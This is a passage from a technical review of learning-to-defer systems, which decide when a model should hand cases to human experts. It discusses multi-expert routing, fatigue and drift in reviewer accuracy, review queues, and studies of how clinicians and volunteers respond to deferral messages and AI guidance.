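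Raghu and colleagues used the two-stage approach in a system for diagnosing eye disease. They kept the diagnostic model fixed and trained two small networks alongside it. One predicted whether doctors would disagree about a photograph, as a stand-in for human error. The other predicted whether the model's grade would differ from the doctors'. They ranked the photographs by predicted human error minus predicted model error, let the model grade those at the top, and left the rest to doctors.

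The error rate fell to roughly 3.5%, compared with 4% for the model alone. Ranking by the model's uncertainty also helped, but less. The model made no errors on the top 44% of photographs in the combined ranking, and none on the top 35% in the uncertainty ranking. Ranking by the true difference in error rates did considerably better than either, so predicting errors more accurately could still help a lot.

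Part of the improvement came because the researchers kept the total number of human grades the same, so each photograph left to doctors received more grades. A hospital that used deferral to employ fewer doctors should expect a smaller gain. The grades came from stored data, and no doctor worked with the system.

Joint training works better when the model is too small to learn everything, because the classifier can be less accurate on cases the person handles well. In simulations with linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the parts separately. On CIFAR-10 with only 2,000 training images, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training. On a larger set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

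Higher accuracy can also come from using more human time. In an experiment with labels from real crowdworkers, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate training 95.1%, but the jointly trained system deferred 48% of images and the separately trained one 21%. At £200 per error and £10 per review, joint training would have the higher expected cost per image, £12.25 compared with £11.87, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. Neither system was trained with a review cost, so these figures don't show how well either could do with one.

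Mozannar and colleagues warn that a jointly trained classifier may also be bad at the cases it defers. This matters if nobody is available to review a case and the model has to decide it, or if reviewers see the model's suggestion. The researchers suggest adding a term to the loss that makes the classifier learn every case.

Neither approach guarantees fair results. In the hate speech test, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated reviewer. It was 0.45 for the system that combined them using separately trained confidence scores, a problem that testing the classifier and the reviewer separately would not have revealed.

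### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the best rule is to find the one most likely to be right on the case and defer if that person is at least as accurate as the model. The rejector therefore has to choose who should answer as well as whether to defer. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended both the softmax and the yes-or-no surrogates to this setting. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that these extensions, like the original surrogates, may miss a perfect solution within a restricted class of models.

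Adding experts can make a trained system worse, even though it should never make the best possible system worse. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a system on ImageNet and gradually added simulated experts, each specialising in five dog breeds. The classifier got worse as they added experts, and eventually the whole system did too.

This happens because, with several experts, the denominator in the softmax formula is 1 plus the sum of all their accuracies. In the hard case above, one expert with 85% accuracy leaves the two classes with shares of 0.35 and 0.19. Ten such experts leave them with 0.07 and 0.04, which makes it much harder to learn which class is right. To fix this, Liu and colleagues reward only one expert on each training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right.

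Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that this remedy also has a problem. Training lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so an expert who starts slightly ahead can stay ahead, and a specialist in rare cases may never be chosen. They instead use a softmax for the classes and a separate, independent yes-or-no estimate for each expert. In their tests, only this method both remained stable as experts joined and beat the classifier alone on all three real datasets. Narasimhan and colleagues had already used a similar combination for a single expert, which makes it a sensible starting point for new systems.

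Experts are not always available and can take only so many cases. *MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) addresses these limits in glaucoma screening, using a frozen model and a pool of 12 experts. The router excludes anyone unavailable for a case, penalizes a missed glaucoma more than a false alarm, and has a target for the average deferral rate. Extra terms in the loss discourage it from sending every case to the same specialist. The system reduced clinical cost compared with the model alone. However, only one of the three patient groups had diagnoses from several ophthalmologists, so the results are weaker evidence about real teams than the size of the pool suggests.

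*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert. The best combination has the lowest total of expected loss and fees. An expert who would otherwise be second best can become the best choice if the information lowers their expected loss by more than its fee.

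#### A budget for expert answers during training

A cap on deferrals limits the work people do once the system is running. Training can also take a lot of human work, because the standard methods need every expert to answer every training case. With 12 experts and 10,000 cases, that is 120,000 answers.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that queries at most one expert about each case. Its two-stage algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers that fit the answers so far. For each new case, it picks an expert at random and calculates how much the candidates' losses could differ on that expert. The larger the possible difference, the more likely it is to query the expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, to keep the sample representative.

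This method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. It is easiest to use when the experts are other AI models, which can answer at any time. With people, somebody would have to arrange the reviews during training.

### What the methods need to know about human decisions

A confidence threshold requires no data about people. The methods in this section all do, and the amount varies widely:

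| Method | Human answers needed for training |
|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag, standard version | One answer to every case |
| Mozannar and Sontag, version for scarce data | Answers to some cases, from which a model predicts whether the person would be wrong on the rest |
| Raghu and colleagues | Usually one to three doctors' grades per photograph |
| Liu and colleagues | Every expert's answer to every case |
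| DeSalvo and colleagues | At most one expert's answer per case |
| Zhan | Answers from whichever experts are available for each case |

Mozannar and Sontag's version for scarce human answers makes the approach more practical. In their crowdworker experiment, they had human answers for 5,000 images and only the true labels for another 50,000. They needed to predict only whether the person would be wrong, which is easier than predicting the person's exact answer.

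All the standard surrogates also require a true answer separate from the human one. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the truth and another radiologist's reading as the human answer. A hospital with only one reading per X-ray can't use it for both, because that radiologist would appear never to make a mistake.

The human answers don't have to come from the person who will review the cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. That helps where staff change often, but the rejector then learns how an average reviewer performs and may be wrong about a particular one.

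Because suitable data is scarce, many experiments use simulated people. In Mozannar and Sontag's main CIFAR-10 test, for example, the expert is perfect on some categories and guesses at random on the others. A rejector can learn such a sharp boundary far more easily than the gradual and inconsistent differences between real cases. Real answers usually come from people who worked without a deferral system, and the methods assume that these people will be just as accurate with one.

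## Why a fixed human accuracy is assumed and what follows when it changes

To prepare a deferral system, most developers collect human answers to every case in a dataset, from people who work through the cases normally and don't know that a model will later sort them. They train the rejector on some of these answers and keep the rest for evaluation. When the rejector defers one of the held-back cases, they count the stored answer as the person's decision. People start reviewing deferred cases only when the system goes live.

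The combined loss treats human accuracy as fixed because M, the person's answer, depends on the case but not on the rejector. It therefore assumes that a reviewer who receives 2,000 difficult cases answers each one exactly as they would have among 10,000 mixed ones.

Assuming that M is fixed lets developers compare thousands of possible rejectors using one set of stored answers. If people's answers depended on the rejector, developers would have to run a separate experiment with people for each one.

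Data from the live system can't easily correct the assumption either. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online fraud detection, where analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. The company has no human answers for the other purchases, so it can't retrain the system on its own records by the standard method. Filling in the missing answers with a model of the analysts doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewed purchases differ systematically from the rest. Leitão and colleagues also warn that decision-makers may change their behaviour as they learn, and that learning to defer does not model this.

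### Two errors in predicting the result

In the invented example, people are right on 96.4% of all 10,000 cases but on only 90% of the 2,000 deferred cases, which are harder than average. A manager who applied the 96.4% average to the deferred cases would expect 72 human errors, or 152 errors in total after adding the 80 silent errors. The true total is the 280 calculated earlier.

Evaluation with stored answers avoids this mistake, because it uses people's answers to the same cases that the system defers. It can't reveal whether people become better or worse at those cases once the system is running. If a is their accuracy on the deferred set, then

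total errors = 80 + 2,000 × (1 − a)

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 20 errors a week:

| Human accuracy on deferred cases | Human errors | Total errors | What the row represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 72 | 152 | Forecast from people's average accuracy |
| 90% | 200 | 280 | Forecast from their accuracy on each type of case |
| 86% | 280 | 360 | Same as people deciding everything |
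| 80% | 400 | 480 | Accuracy ten points lower than forecast |
| 75% | 500 | 580 | Same as the model deciding everything |

If human accuracy falls below 86%, the combined system makes more errors than people would alone, and below 75% it makes more than the model would alone. Including the cost of reviews leaves even less room for accuracy to fall. At £200 per error and £10 per review, the system costs £116,000 a week when human accuracy is 80%, the same as letting the model decide every case.

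Coverage and selective risk would stay at 80% and 1% throughout, so neither would reveal the problem.

When people become less accurate, the loss in overall accuracy depends on how many cases the system defers. In the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues, a system that defers 1% of photographs would lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy if the volunteers' accuracy fell by ten points. Human accuracy could also rise, for example because reviewers have more time for each case. If reviewers were right on 95% of the deferred cases in the invented example, there would be 180 errors in total.

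### Accuracy that falls with workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make human accuracy depend on how many cases the person has already reviewed. They call their method FALCON. It assumes that people warm up at the start of a session and then tire. If n is the number of cases reviewed so far, accuracy is

w(n) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · (n / a)² while n is at most a

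w(n) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + exp(k · (n − b))) after that

The starting accuracy is *w₀*, the peak is *w₁* and the floor is *w₂*. Accuracy peaks after *a* cases, the decline is half complete after *b* cases, and *k* sets its steepness. With one set of values from the paper and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after 10 reviews. It falls to 85% after 75 reviews and to about 72% after 100.

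Only deferred cases add to n, so deferring a case now can make the person less accurate on later ones. The best rule therefore has to account for the effect of each choice on later cases, whereas standard learning to defer treats each case separately. FALCON uses reinforcement learning, in which a program runs many simulated sessions and adjusts its choices to increase the number of right answers. Before each choice, the program receives the image and the workload so far.

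The method also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the person. For coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. During training, the penalty for breaking either limit grows for as long as the system breaks it. Both limits are there to hit a chosen coverage, and the lower one is not based on any estimate of how much practice people need to stay skilled.

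#### Results with simulated people

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects (CIFAR-100), colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They measured average accuracy across all coverage levels (the area under the accuracy-coverage curve). FALCON scored highest on all four sets, beating the best standard method by between 0.9 points (colon tissue) and 3.0 points (CIFAR-100).

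The advantage was larger when people tired faster. These are the CIFAR-100 results for systems trained on each pattern of fatigue:

| Simulated human accuracy | FALCON | Best standard method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Peaks at around 40 steps, then declines gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

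FALCON kept its lead on these patterns without being retrained. Simply giving a standard method a memory of the session did not work as well. This improved results when the system deferred few cases but worsened them when it deferred many.

The people in all these tests were simulated. In the main CIFAR-100 test, their accuracy peaked between 80% and 100% and could fall towards a floor of 40% to 50%. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from Cowley and Gale's (1997) study of mammogram reading, in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best when the simulated reviewers followed that curve, although their task was to classify colon tissue rather than read mammograms.

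The simulation also leaves out the difficulty of individual cases. At a given workload, the simulated person is as likely to be right on a hard image as on an easy one, and every image is equally tiring. In the invented example, people's accuracy varies from 85% to 98% with the type of case. A system that defers mainly hard cases might tire people faster than FALCON predicts, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

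### Accuracy that changes over time

FALCON needs an assumption about the shape of the fatigue curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead let the system learn any pattern from data. Their rule is the standard one with a time t added to the human side. The system defers when

Pₜ(Mₜ = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x)

The model's side has no t, because the researchers assume that the task itself stays the same.

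A change in human accuracy matters to this rule only if it changes whether the model or a person is the better choice. On the middling cases in the invented example, the model is right 85% of the time and a review has to add at least five points to be worthwhile, so people need to be right at least 90% of the time. If their accuracy drops from 95% to 91%, the system should still defer, but if it drops to 88%, the model should take over.

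Mou and colleagues built two versions. One has a separate deferral score for each position in a session, such as the tenth case. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. The network takes as input the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. When the model decides a case itself, there is no new human answer to check, so the network reuses the last result.

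#### How much the recent record helps

The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The network improved on standard learning to defer for all three, but most of the gain did not come from the expert's record:

| Annotator | Standard learning to defer | Network with the expert's record | Network without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
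| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The network had already learned during training when each expert tended to get worse, so the record helped more when an expert departed from that pattern. When the researchers added an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy for five steps, the record improved results by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The network's overall lead over the standard method shrank during the drop, from 2.2 points to 0.7 for annotator 1004, because the network still relied partly on the old pattern.

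Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers per person. This is better evidence than a simulated curve, because real answers reflect that people find some images harder than others. But these annotators had labelled every image in their sessions without a deferral system, so the test still assumes that deferral would not have changed their answers.

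The other two tests used only simulated experts:

- **Chest X-rays (CheXpert):** the expert's accuracy followed a pattern from radiologists' working weeks. The score for separating patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for one group of radiologists and from 0.77 to 0.81 for another.
- **Hate speech:** the expert worked through tweets in blocks of ten. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points on three invented patterns, including one in which the expert improved with practice.

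#### How large real changes are

People's accuracy can vary during a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), in which readers correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

It is less clear whether such changes are usually large enough to matter for deferral. The three annotators came from a pool of 2,571, of whom only 18 became more than ten points less accurate between the first and second halves of their session. For the X-ray test, when the researchers scaled the working-week pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the variation was too small to change the deferral decisions. They therefore amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and they call this a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. The test shows that the method can follow large swings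 in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a similar benefit in an ordinary hospital.

### Reviewers with a queue

Reviewers' time is limited and variable. If a system sends 2,000 cases a week to a team that can review 1,800, the backlog grows by 200 every week, however accurate the reviewers are. The harm from a deferral then includes the delay it causes to later cases.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem for online platforms in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite Facebook's 2023 figures of about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. In their model, the system immediately keeps or removes each new post, and separately decides whether to put it in the queue for human review. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, and wrongly removing a harmless one is also a loss.

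Their algorithm, BACID, weighs the expected loss from leaving a post unreviewed against the current queue:

1. Estimate the loss per hour if the post stays up and if it comes down, and take the smaller.
2. Multiply by the number of hours for which people will be viewing the post.
3. Multiply by a fixed weight that sets how much errors matter compared with delay.
4. Send the post to reviewers if the result is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting.

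Suppose the smaller loss is 0.5 an hour, the post will be viewed for 48 hours and the weight is 0.5. Multiplying these gives 12, so BACID sends the post for review only if fewer than 12 similar posts are waiting. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks from the type of post with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

A fixed confidence threshold ignores the queue, so it sends too many posts to reviewers at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng proved that the average extra loss from relying only on the model, or only on people, can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. With BACID, this loss grows only with the square root of that time, and no deterministic method can improve on that rate.

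BACID requires estimates of how harmful each type of post tends to be, and a second version learns these from completed reviews. This version sometimes sends a post to reviewers mainly because the label will improve later decisions, but it allows only one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

#### Language models and busy experts

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models. The model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. If h is that accuracy, the best rule is to defer when

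(cost of an error) × (1 − h) > cost of a review + expected cost of the extra waiting

The right-hand side grows with the queue, so the system should accept less accurate answers when experts are busy. In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. Without the waiting penalty, the system would follow Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75. The experts finished a case in 35% of rounds, so the paper's formula lowers the threshold to 0.69 or less even when the queue is empty.

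The algorithm, KL-PBD, starts from a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy at each level and raises it as expert answers arrive. With a simple average, the system may stop deferring at a level where the model happens to do well on its first few checked answers, and then never receive the expert answers that would show the estimate was too high.

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm with two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K and NuminaMath) and one set of medical questions (MedMCQA). They measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the model's accuracy from the start. A less cautious version of KL-PBD had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. Treating the agreement score as the probability of a correct answer worked fairly well in mathematics, but on the medical questions it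 led to 20 to 65 times as much regret. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

Both queue models make the assumption of fixed human accuracy stricter by treating every reviewer as always right. They are useful for deciding how many cases a team can handle, but they would not show that a larger workload was making reviewers less accurate.

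### Reactions to the deferral rule itself

A deferral rule can affect people through how much work it sends them, what information comes with each case, and which cases they see. FALCON covers only the amount of work. The accuracy of Mou and colleagues' simulated expert depends on the time step and not on deferral, so the expert tires just as quickly if the system sends it nothing.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, come closest to modelling how reviewers react to the system's design. Their method chooses whether to defer a case, what to show the reviewer about the model's prediction, and how to combine the two answers. It allows the reviewer's answer to depend on what they see. The method learns the likely result of each choice from past data, and an organisation can later change the cost assigned to a review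 without retraining.

They tested it on judgements about art and sarcasm, using a simulator fitted to records of real people who received AI advice. The better version scored 0.792 on sarcasm after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for involving a person, compared with 0.776 for the model alone. On art, it did no better than the model alone. The test also assumed that each person had already given a first answer and stated their confidence in it, so it doesn't show how much human work a deferral system could save.

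Gao and colleagues still hold the mix of cases fixed. In their method, a reviewer's answer can depend on the display for the current case, but not on which other cases the rule has sent. None of these methods models the effect of those other cases, although the experiment with real participants in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people's responses varied with the mix of classes they received.

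The invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose people's accuracy falls by ten points on both types of deferred case, to 85% on middling cases and 75% on hard ones. The model is now as accurate as people on the middling cases, so an adaptive system should let the model decide them. Total errors stay at 480 and the organisation saves £10,000 a week in reviews. But people now see only hard cases. If that lowers their accuracy again, to below 70%, the rule will assign the hard cases to the model too, leaving people with none. Each allocation is right given the latest measurements, but those measurements are partly a result of the previous allocation.

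Skill can also change over months or years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this, not a deferral algorithm. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker alongside human experts, whose skill declines without practice. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, the best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. When it first fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in an organisation with a weaker checker. These numbers come from chosen parameters, not measurements. To account for such effects, a deferral system would have to consider how much practice a case gives people as well as the chance of a right answer.

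### The feedback each method needs

The methods also differ in what an organisation has to record:

| Method | What can change | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Human accuracy, with workload | A plausible range of fatigue curves for training, then a count of deferred cases |
| Mou and colleagues | Human accuracy, over time | Human answers in time order for training, then checks on some deferred cases |
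| Lykouris and Weng | The queue and what the system knows about posts | Queue lengths and completed reviews |
| Saketos and colleagues | The queue and what the system knows about the model's accuracy | Queue length and completed reviews |
| Gao and colleagues | Human answers, with the information on screen | Past cases with known outcomes, in which reviewers saw different displays |

FALCON's count is easy to keep, but it can't show whether a particular reviewer is tired. Mou and colleagues' method can respond to the individual if someone checks the reviewer's answers against an independent source of truth. In their tests, late or missing checks reduced the benefit only slightly. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use the same records to monitor workers, and suggest using the records only for deferral decisions.

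The queue methods avoid this extra checking by treating the reviewer's answer as the truth, so they can misjudge the model's accuracy if reviewers get worse. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a group of yes-or-no cases and reviewers on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 77% of the cases, so the system will estimate the model's accuracy at 77%. It may then send more cases to reviewers whose accuracy has already fallen.

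The methods that learn while running get no feedback from cases the system closes itself. If a system stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses this kind of exploration for a changing pool of experts, where the system gets feedback only on the choice it made.

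## How people respond when told that the model has deferred

Two experiments tested whether people judge a deferred case as they would if no model were involved. In one, people sorting wildlife photographs were more accurate when told that the model had deferred. In the other, clinicians treating hospital patients missed more of the treatments their patients needed when told this.

### Wildlife photographs

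Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online to review photographs that their wildlife system had deferred. The participants practised on ten photographs with the model's help, then judged 80 more on a scale from definitely no animal to definitely an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs with the model's prediction, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with both and 20 with neither. None of them knew that the model had deferred all 80. The researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

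| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferral not mentioned** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Deferral mentioned** | 61.9% | about 59% |

Overall, telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing them the model's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. The figures are approximate and calculated from the averages in the paper.

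Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral message to mean that a photograph was difficult, and concentrated harder. This is only a plausible guess, because they did not record how long people spent on each photograph. The message also appeared on half of the photographs, whereas reviewers in a working system might see it on every case and stop noticing it. This would be separate from any effect of the harder mix of cases.

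#### Why the prediction did harm

People and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, people were right 66.3% of the time on photographs the model got right, but only 50.5% on those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. This limits what deferral can achieve, because people are least reliable on the cases the model gets wrong.

It also helps to explain why showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When the model was right, most people would have been right anyway, so seeing its prediction prevented few mistakes. People were often unsure when the model was wrong, which made them easier to mislead. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong, compared with telling people nothing about the model. The prediction also influenced people's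 low-confidence judgements more than their confident ones.

The deferral message gave people some protection against wrong predictions. Their accuracy fell to 41.9% when they saw a wrong prediction without the message, but was about the same as chance when they saw one with it.

Showing the prediction may still help if the model is right often enough on the cases it defers. If the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 points stayed the same, that would take a model that was right on more than about 63% of them. The wildlife system's model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its prediction would do slight harm. In the invented example, the model is right on 75% of the deferred set, and showing its answer might well help. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took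 the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral, but their results differed in other ways.

If the deferral message raised accuracy by the same 3.5 points in the invented example, it would prevent 70 errors a week.

### Hospital patients

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues made three decisions about each patient: whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of these conditions, or none. The researchers prepared 45 cases from real hospital records, and each clinician treated nine of them.

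The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, a tool scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the words "the model defers to you" in place of potentially harmful scores. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

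These are the results for the decisions where the AI's advice was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, as a share of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice brought unneeded treatments back to roughly their original level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily.

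Since this system closes no cases, clinicians made all these mistakes while reviewing the patient's details themselves.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the rise in missed treatments. Diagnostic accuracy, the main preregistered outcome, almost fully recovered, from 53% with wrong advice to 62% when the tool withheld it, compared with 63% without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the difference.

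#### A nearly perfect choice of what to hide

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which of the 135 predictions to hide. They marked 28 for withholding, and only about 10% of these were right. The 107 they always showed were right about 91% of the time. A working system would not know the diagnoses, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. Using the diagnoses let the researchers study clinicians' reactions to a deferral separately from the quality of the deferral rule.

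The advice on the remaining 107 predictions improved treatment accuracy from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those who saw some deferrals. Combining these figures with the results for the other 28 predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective withholding. Selective withholding therefore looks best overall, but a less accurate deferral mechanism could easily lose that advantage.

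The difference between 81% and 83% may be due to chance. However, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a "scarcity effect", in which people responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often. If clinicians react the same way, hiding some predictions could give the others more influence, including any that are wrong.

#### Differences between groups of clinicians

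Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. In a separate comparison, they looked at clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their practice and those who had not.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy with advice withheld | Missed treatments, without AI → advice withheld |
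|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% → 43% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% → 41% |
| Had used such a tool (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% → 37% |
| Had not used one (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% → 43% |

Missed treatments hardly rose among clinicians with experience of such tools, which was the most striking difference between groups. These clinicians may have understood better what a deferral meant, in which case training might help. But the study was too small to test such differences, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians.

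### Why the two results differ

The wildlife task required one yes-or-no judgement, while the clinicians made three and usually still saw scores for some of the conditions. If the tool gives heart failure a score of 90 and defers on pneumonia, the clinician may look less hard for pneumonia because heart failure already explains the patient's shortness of breath. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians showed this kind of availability bias, the tendency to favour explanations that come to mind easily.

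People may also have interpreted "deferred" differently depending on where it appeared. On a single photograph, it suggests that the image is difficult. Beside two scores for other conditions, a missing score can look like a sign that the tool found nothing, even to someone who has just confirmed that it doesn't mean this. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the tool deferred (1.27 out of 4 for difficulty) than without AI (1.17). Any extra effort they made as a result was not enough to prevent the extra missed treatments.

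The participants also differed, and members of the public who were doing little better than chance may have had more to gain from concentrating than clinicians who were used to making such decisions. The two wildlife experts are too few to show whether expertise matters.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Bondi and colleagues compared photographs with and without the deferral message. Jabbour and colleagues had no group in which the tool left out a score without comment, so the blank beside the other scores, rather than the message, could have caused the missed treatments. The wildlife study also reported overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false alarms, which could have hidden a similar change in the type of error.

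When people have a single yes-or-no question to answer, a reasonable starting point is to tell them that the model has deferred and hide its unreliable prediction. When they make several related judgements, developers should measure missed cases separately, because overall accuracy can recover while people still miss many cases.

### Passing guidance along with the case

Some researchers object that deferral gives people no help with the hardest cases. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) propose an alternative called learning to guide, in which the model describes relevant features of a case and a person makes every decision. They argue that this avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial answer or impression.

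The objection that people get no help with deferred cases is fair, but the objection about anchoring is less convincing. If the model decides a case itself, or defers it without showing a prediction, no reviewer sees an answer to anchor on. The written guidance in learning to guide could introduce anchoring, and the method doesn't reduce the number of decisions people make, as deferral does.

#### Guidance after a first answer

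Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, kept that saving by offering guidance only on deferred cases. Their language model checks reports of spinal scans for narrowing that can press on nerves. It decides the cases it is confident about. For the cases it defers, it gives its best reason for and against the diagnosis, a short conclusion and a probability.

Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, took part in a test of this guidance. Each participant judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. When their answer differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their mind. Otherwise, they moved on.

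All 20 people became more accurate, and with guidance they did better on average than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they did not simply give in whenever it disagreed.

Asking people for an answer first is a sensible protection against anchoring, because they form their own view before they see the model's. But the pilot had no group that was told only that the model disagreed, without written reasons. Some participants might have corrected their mistakes after that warning alone. The design also can't correct errors that the person and the model share, since matching answers never trigger guidance. The wildlife results suggest that such errors could be common among deferred cases. Strong and colleagues say that clinicians would need training about anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one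 already believes.

#### Guidance before an answer

In later work on learning to guide, people see the guidance from the start. In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a description of a chest X-ray. The researchers trained it to write descriptions that should lead to better diagnoses, using a second model to predict how good those diagnoses would be.

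Most of their tests used simulated experts. In the one test with a doctor, a lung specialist assessed 55 X-rays using descriptions from this system and from a standard one. With the new descriptions, the specialist correctly identified 46 of 100 findings, up from 36, but false findings also rose from 108 to 143. The doctor may have accepted findings because the text mentioned them, but the study can't confirm this because the doctor never assessed the X-rays without guidance.

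Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, tried to reduce anchoring by giving arguments both for and against each condition that a model flags. With this guidance, two language models acting as doctors scored higher on a combined measure of missed and false findings, one rising from 47.1 to 50.8 out of 100 and the other from 42.3 to 48.9. These results provide little evidence about anchoring in people, because the only human test involved two clinicians who made 15 decisions each. The researchers say that they need a much larger study.

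The system also gives doctors less control than its description suggests. They can review only the conditions that the model flags, so the model in effect rules out the rest. On test X-rays, the filter missed an average of 43% of the conditions present, and balanced arguments about the flagged conditions can't correct those mistakes.

#### Letting the system decide when to guide

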